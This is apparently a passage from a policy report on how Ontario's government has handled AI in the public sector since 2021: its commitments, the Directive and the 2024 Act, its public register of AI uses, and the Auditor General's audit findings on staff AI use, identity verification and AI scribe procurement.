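| AI guidance | Amend existing rules to include the guidance where appropriate | September to December 2021 |
| AI guidance | Consult the public on how to adopt the guidance | November 2021 to January 2022 |
| AI guidance | Write an adoption plan | February to April 2022 |
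| Inventory | Run a baseline survey and review web traffic | September 2021 to October 2022 |
| Inventory | Research what users want | October 2021 to February 2022 |
| Inventory | Publish the results | March 2022 |
| Inventory | Commit to reasonable adjustments to the catalogue | April 2022 |

The two October 2022 dates are probably mistakes for October 2021. The plan ended in April 2022, and the government consulted people on the "beta" principles in November 2021, presumably after publishing them.

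The last inventory milestone was only to "commit to" adjustments, so the government could have met all four milestones without changing any entries. None of the four involved looking for systems that the inventory had missed. An inventory that is pleasant to use can still omit most of the systems a government runs, and those omissions matter more to "No AI in secret" than ease of use does. In his message introducing the plan, the minister promised more information on how the government would "create an inventory of AI use across government", which suggests that he didn't think the eight entries were already such an inventory.

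### What became of the milestones

The government named the GO Open Data Association, a community-led group headed by Jury Konga, as the plan's independent monitor. The group's members had experience with open data and knew Ontario's work in the area. The government also promised regular updates on a public tracker, town hall meetings, and regular discussions with the six-person panel that had overseen the consultation.

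The Open Government Partnership's *Ontario, Canada* lists no monitoring report on this plan. The pages for both action plan commitments mark the inception report, an early review by the plan's monitor, as "Not available". The association could have published something elsewhere. In August 2026, more than four years after the plan ended, the Partnership still described Ontario as "currently implementing" the two commitments, but this more likely reflects an outdated web page than continuing work.

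Ontario's first plan had received much closer attention. Daniel Paré, a University of Ottawa professor, reviewed it as an independent researcher. The Open Government Partnership's *Ontario Final Report 2017* (2018) recorded that the province had completed all three commitments on time, and recommended that it set up "inclusive, permanent dialogue mechanisms" for drafting future plans.

There is clear evidence for only one of the eight milestones in the 2021 plan, the publication of the "beta" principles. The Law Commission of Ontario dates their release to January 2022, about three months late if the deadline was October 2021. The government published them on its website, in *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, with an email address for comments. It had promised to put them on GitHub, but its principles page there still had the "alpha" version in May 2024.

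The delay also affected the public consultation, which was due to end in the month the principles came out. The Law Commission mentions only "targeted consultations" after the September plan. It doesn't mention a public survey, an amended rule, an adoption plan, any research on the inventory or a separate set of actions published that fall. Its account is only a few paragraphs long, so these omissions don't prove that nothing happened. But the commission was well placed to know. The government had listed it as a participant in the work on the guidance, and Amy Bihari, one of the officials who presented the proposal to Civic Tech Toronto, was on the report's advisory panel.

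The Government of Ontario now publishes a list of its AI uses, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*. The files are from December 2025, which is too late to show whether the government did the user research it had planned for 2021 and 2022.

The Law Commission praised the government's progress in June 2022 but thought the legal status, scope, transparency and enforceability of its promises were still unresolved. It again called for legislation and said there should be no high-risk systems until the Framework was in place. It had become less demanding about who should have to follow the rules. In 2021 it had wanted one framework for every public body under provincial jurisdiction, including municipalities and the police. In 2022 it instead asked the province to help municipalities and local agencies develop their own standards, and to put criminal justice tools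 such as facial recognition under a separate framework.

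## What Ontario did with the commitments after 2021

The Ontario government published the "beta" version of its AI principles in January 2022, then took almost three years to adopt rules that its own staff had to follow. It published the Framework in September 2023, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's report *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). The law firm Blakes noted that the government introduced Bill 194, which dealt with cyber security, privacy and AI, on 13 May 2024.

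The legislature passed the bill on 25 November 2024 (Fasken, *Ontario's Public Sector Cyber Security Legislation Receives Royal Assent*, 2024). The bill created the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 ("the 2024 Act"), which lets the province regulate AI across the public sector. Six days later, the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive ("the Directive"), an internal rule for ministries and provincial agencies, took effect. The government has since removed the "beta" principles from its Framework page, which now refers readers to six principles in the Directive.

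An AI Expert Working Group, chaired by University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa, advises the government on the Framework. The government lists eight other members: three more professors, an intellectual property lawyer, an executive of the Vector Institute, the head of the Digital Governance Council, and people from two technology companies. The government says it consults experts from industry, academia and civil society, but none of the nine biographies mentions a civil liberties group, a legal clinic, or a disability or Indigenous organization.

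### The commitments today

The government now calls the three commitments "strategic priorities", and it has rewritten the text under each.

| Commitment | What the government promised in 2021 | What it promises now |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in secret | People will know when, why and how it uses algorithms, and what their rights are if harm occurs | A "clear understanding" of how and when it uses AI |
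| AI use Ontarians can trust | Guardrails before use, risk assessment, and best practices to mitigate harm | To define the risks clearly and work to prevent them |
| AI that serves all Ontarians | AI that serves the public good and protects rights, with an alternative for people who want to avoid it | Processes "to learn more about decisions made with the use of AI" |

"No AI in secret" no longer includes the "why" or mentions people's rights. It also covers "AI", whereas one of the 2021 versions covered "algorithms", so a simple program that checks benefit applications against fixed criteria probably falls outside it. The second commitment is arguably stronger because it now refers to preventing harm rather than mitigating it, but the government no longer says the guardrails must come first.

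The third commitment has changed the most. It originally covered discrimination, surveillance and privacy. It is now the second commitment to promise information, and it doesn't specify who will learn more about the decisions.

Some of the lost material reappears in the Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*. One of its principles is that AI use should be "human rights affirming and non-discriminatory", and another calls for "meaningful explanations of decisions". But the Directive separates its principles, which "help inform decision-making", from its requirements. The requirements oblige ministries to disclose that they use AI and to give people somewhere to ask about it, but they don't oblige anyone to explain a particular decision.

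### Law or guidance

The Directive is more binding than the guidelines the government proposed in 2021. Cabinet's management board issued it under a statute, deputy ministers and agency heads have to implement it, and every employee of a ministry or provincial agency has to follow it.

The Directive still lacks what the Law Commission of Ontario wanted from legislation. The management board can amend it without going to the legislature. The board can also exempt a ministry from all or part of the Directive in "exceptional circumstances", and the Directive does not require it to publish the exemption. The Directive sets no penalties. It leaves to later guidance how the rules apply to systems that were already running, which the Law Commission did not want exempted.

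Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* could apply much more widely. Its definition of a public sector entity includes municipal institutions, school boards and children's aid societies as well as provincial bodies. But its AI duties take effect only through regulations. To regulate hospitals' use of AI, for example, cabinet would first have to name hospitals in a regulation and describe the circumstances in which the duties apply. It would then have to specify what hospitals must tell the public, what their accountability frameworks must contain, and which steps they must take to manage risk. Until then, hospitals have no duties under the AI sections.

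Cabinet has made two regulations under the Act, both in effect since 1 July 2026, and neither is about AI. According to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* web page, one requires hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies to assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The other requires school boards to notify families when they share a student's personal digital information with outside software. So the government has already worked out how to regulate many of the bodies that AI rules would cover. The Act also lets the minister issue binding directives on cyber security and on children's technology without waiting for a regulation, but not on AI.

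In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded patient information at an Ontario hospital meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. The hospital's case went to the privacy commissioner under existing health privacy law. But the Directive doesn't cover hospitals, and the AI part of the 2024 Act wouldn't have required this hospital to control such tools in advance.

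In 2024 the Law Commission argued that Bill 194 fell short of the province's own commitments. The text of the Act supports that view, as its sections never mention bias, discrimination or human rights and contain no right to an explanation or to contest a decision. Open North, a Canadian data governance nonprofit, criticized the bill over public participation. The bill took about six months from introduction to royal assent, and Cardy (2025), in *Ontario's new public sector cybersecurity and AI law now in force*, described it as "swiftly advancing" through the process.

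The Law Commission wanted the statute itself to establish the register, assessments, remedies and oversight, but Ontario's statute only allows cabinet to create some of these later. There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to regulations, and the Law Commission wanted regulations too.

Even a full set of regulations would give individuals little to enforce. Under section 13 of the Act, failing to comply doesn't affect the validity of any decision. If a regulation required a benefits office to disclose its use of AI and the office didn't, a rejected applicant couldn't have the refusal overturned on that ground. Under section 12, the Act also creates no private duty of care, so it wouldn't help the applicant sue for negligence. Human rights and administrative law would still apply.

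The government defends its record by saying Ontario was the first province or territory to set guardrails for AI in the public sector. The Auditor General partly supports this claim, noting that as of September 2025, only Quebec and the federal government also had a dedicated, public AI strategy for their public sectors. In *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*, the government promises to keep consulting "as we consider potential requirements for the broader public sector".

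That wording was still online in August 2026. In September, the OECD's policy database entry *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) described the AI part of the Act as a set of powers to make regulations. On 30 November, the province released an industrial strategy for AI that aims for 115,000 jobs and for 65% of businesses to adopt the technology (Casaletto, 2026, *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres*). *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), an assessment by the Canadian Shield Institute, an independent policy institute, found that the strategy offers trust frameworks, some still to come, but no commitment to legislate on AI systems. As of early December 2026, the AI part of the 2024 Act apparently still does not bind anyone.

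### The public register

Ontario does now have an AI register. The Directive requires ministries to help publish a list of their AI uses, and the government opened it on 1 December 2025, a year after the Directive took effect. After the update of 9 June 2026, the Government of Ontario listed three systems, all of them tools for its own staff. The Auditor General's list of "key" systems from September 2025 had six. The two lists overlap less than one would expect:

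| System | Purpose | Launch date given | Auditor General's list | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat, apparently the register's "Generative AI Assistant" | General chatbot for staff | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| REGi | Finds requirements in Ontario's laws and regulations | June 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Social assistance chatbot | Answers caseworkers' policy questions | December 2025 | No | Yes |
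| Copilot for Microsoft 365 | AI inside office software | Pilot October 2024, wide release December 2025 | Yes | No |
| Cyber Control Tower | Answers staff questions about driver and vehicle transactions | December 2025 | Yes | No |
| Document Verification Service | Checks people's identity by facial recognition | Not announced | Yes | No |
| Position Information Questionnaire | Summarizes staff survey responses | October 2026 | Yes | No |

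The gaps may have innocent explanations. The register omits systems still in planning, so a delayed launch would explain some of them. It also omits uses that officials consider too sensitive to disclose, for reasons such as security, law enforcement or commercial confidentiality. The entry for the general chatbot may be meant to cover both Copilot products. An outsider can't tell which explanation applies, because the government doesn't even publish a count of what it has left out.

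The Government of Ontario's *AI use cases in the OPS* also excludes systems that "follow set rules without learning", so a fixed benefit check would be missing from it. Agencies have to publish their own lists, but the Directive doesn't require hospitals, municipalities or school boards to publish one. As late as May 2025, the province's older catalogue page, Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, had eight entries, including a soil-mapping tool and a COVID-19 self-assessment, neither of which is in the new register. A chatbot for caseworkers didn't exist yet, so it can't have been among the eight.

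Each entry describes the system's purpose, users, data and human oversight in a line or two. The entries have no field for test results, the vendor's name or the impact assessment that the Law Commission had wanted officials to publish.

The social assistance chatbot is the entry that affects the public most. It answers policy questions for more than 10,000 staff, and the government says it will support "consistent policy interpretation and application". A caseworker who gets a wrong answer could wrongly refuse a claim. The Directive requires ministries to tell the public when AI is "involved in decision-making directly affecting" them, but doesn't say whether advising the person who decides counts as involvement. The register accurately labels the chatbot internal and not autonomous, but a claimant couldn't learn from those labels that it had played a part in their case.

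### Checks before and after launch

Under the Directive, a ministry that wants to use AI must write down the problem it wants to solve and determine whether AI is justified. It must then identify the risks, assign a risk level, apply controls in proportion, monitor the system and update the assessment. This is the risk-based approach the government had left open in 2021, but the Directive doesn't define the risk levels or specify which controls apply to each.

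Ministries fill in a workbook and submit it to a committee of senior officials, set up in December 2024. The committee reviews the risks and endorses the project, and a second body approves it. The Auditor General found that the ministry in charge of AI had not yet established roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects after endorsement. Ontario had built most of the up-front review that the civil liberties association wanted but very little of the continuing scrutiny that the two institutes wanted, even though survey respondents had ranked continuous testing first.

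The audit covered January to November 2025. Auditors interviewed officials, tested a selection of AI projects from the previous five years against the Directive, and examined security assessments, procurement files and usage data.

They found that 12,000 public servants visited about 400 AI websites on the government's network between April and August 2025. A Microsoft security tool rated 244 of those sites five or lower out of ten. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site the government had approved, accounted for about 6% of use. Only 1,800 of 55,000 staff had completed the optional training on responsible use.

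The 244 sites are 60% of the sites visited, not 60% of the visits. The auditors didn't show that anyone had uploaded personal information. The ministry couldn't have known whether anyone had, because it had no controls to monitor what staff did on the sites, which is a serious failing in itself.

Government presentations obtained by Global News were more positive, reporting that more than 15,000 civil servants used Copilot every week and that Ontario had the highest use of Copilot Chat in the country. Both accounts can be true because the presentations compared Ontario with other governments, while the auditors compared Copilot with other websites. Global News also reported that staff were banned from using ChatGPT and Google Gemini in most cases. If so, the audit shows that the ban achieved little without enforcement.

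The Document Verification Service is a better test of the Directive. It will let people prove their identity online by taking a live video, and the government expects to use it later for services such as social assistance. The Directive calls for testing on representative data. The vendor's 2022 test had 214 participants, a group the vendor called "too small" in its report. A 2023 test of the system's defences against faked faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry didn't challenge either report and had no plan to monitor for bias after launch.

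A test with 214 participants can miss errors that affect a minority group. Suppose the group makes up 5% of participants, or about 11 people, and the system wrongly rejects 5% of people in that group. The chance that it accepts all 11 is 0.95^11, or about 57%. The test would more likely than not record no failures in the group, and thousands of people could later be locked out of a service.

This case supports both sides of the 2021 argument about timing. The weakness was visible in the documents before launch, so a proper early review would have caught it. But the ministry had those documents and did not object, and an outside auditor had to raise the problem.

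### What happened when vendors vouched for themselves

The audit also examined AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical appointment and write the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors that health-care providers can buy from. The agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Of the 20 approved systems, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests.

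Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these systems make mistakes in a clinic, and doctors are supposed to check the notes. The scoring is harder to defend, because accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 159. Security, accuracy and bias controls were worth 123 points in total, so a bidder that scored zero on all three could still have earned 407, above the pass mark of 371.

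Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give these criteria more weight, arguing that the mandatory criteria in an earlier stage had to be counted too. That argument is weak because nobody checked whether vendors met the mandatory criteria. Vendors passed that stage by attesting to their own compliance. Eleven of the 20 submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no privacy or threat assessment. The bidding rules had allowed them to promise documents later. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association had warned in 2021 that self-certification wasn't enough, and this case clearly supports that warning. It provides less evidence about the two institutes' proposal for independent certifiers, which nobody tried here.

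Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores and require evidence of bias testing in future. The ministry agreed with all five recommendations addressed to it. It said it had since blocked high-risk AI websites, and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. For the identity service, it reported a phased launch, alternatives such as in-person service, and testing with diverse users. The alternatives would partly fulfil the 2021 promise of an alternative process. The Auditor General has not verified any of this and plans to follow up after two years.

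### Appeals, bans and oversight

The Directive does not give people a new way to contest a decision. Ministries must offer an "accessible avenue" for questions about AI, but this "does not create a new avenue for seeking review". People keep any appeal rights they already had. Someone who could appeal a benefit refusal still can, though they may have to do so without knowing how the AI contributed to it.

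Ontario has not banned any uses of AI, although in 2021 the government offered to assess whether it should. The 2024 Act allows cabinet to prohibit uses by regulation, but the Auditor General found that the ministry had not identified any practice or area to ban. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act prohibits social scoring by governments and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The ministry agreed to strengthen its strategy and promised standards, governance structures and clear priorities, but did not mention prohibitions.

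Criminal justice remains a particular gap. Law360 Canada's *Ontario urged to regulate AI use in criminal justice sector* reports that a law reform institute has urged the province to adopt a framework for AI in that sector, warning that people will otherwise face more police surveillance and privacy violations.

Oversight of the Directive is mostly internal. Ministries report their AI uses and risks each year to the ministry responsible for the Directive, which reports to a cabinet committee. The Auditor General is independent but examines AI only when she chooses to. The privacy and human rights commissioners can act within their own fields. Both offices asked in 2021 for a general power to monitor and audit government AI, but neither has it.

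On 21 January 2026 the two offices published joint principles. Scassa, who chairs the government's working group, wrote that the principles fill a "governance gap" left by the province's delay in developing its rules. In a letter to the head of the public service, the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, the commissioners compared their principles with the Directive's and said that the two "align and complement" each other.

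The commissioners' recommendations differ from the Directive in some large ways. They want AI systems to meet independent testing standards before launch, whereas the Directive requires that a system work "as intended". They also want privacy, human rights and algorithmic impact assessments from the outset, independent review, and protection for whistleblowers. They say people should have at least a right of review for automated decisions that aren't high-risk, and should be able to opt out and have a human decide when a high-risk decision could materially affect their well-being.

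The independent testing standard would have caught the problem with the identity service, where the ministry relied on the vendor's reports. But the principles are guidance, so a ministry that ignores them breaks no new rule. Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, acknowledged this when she said regulations under the 2024 Act would bring "binding parameters". Global News reported that she hoped they would come "sooner rather than later".
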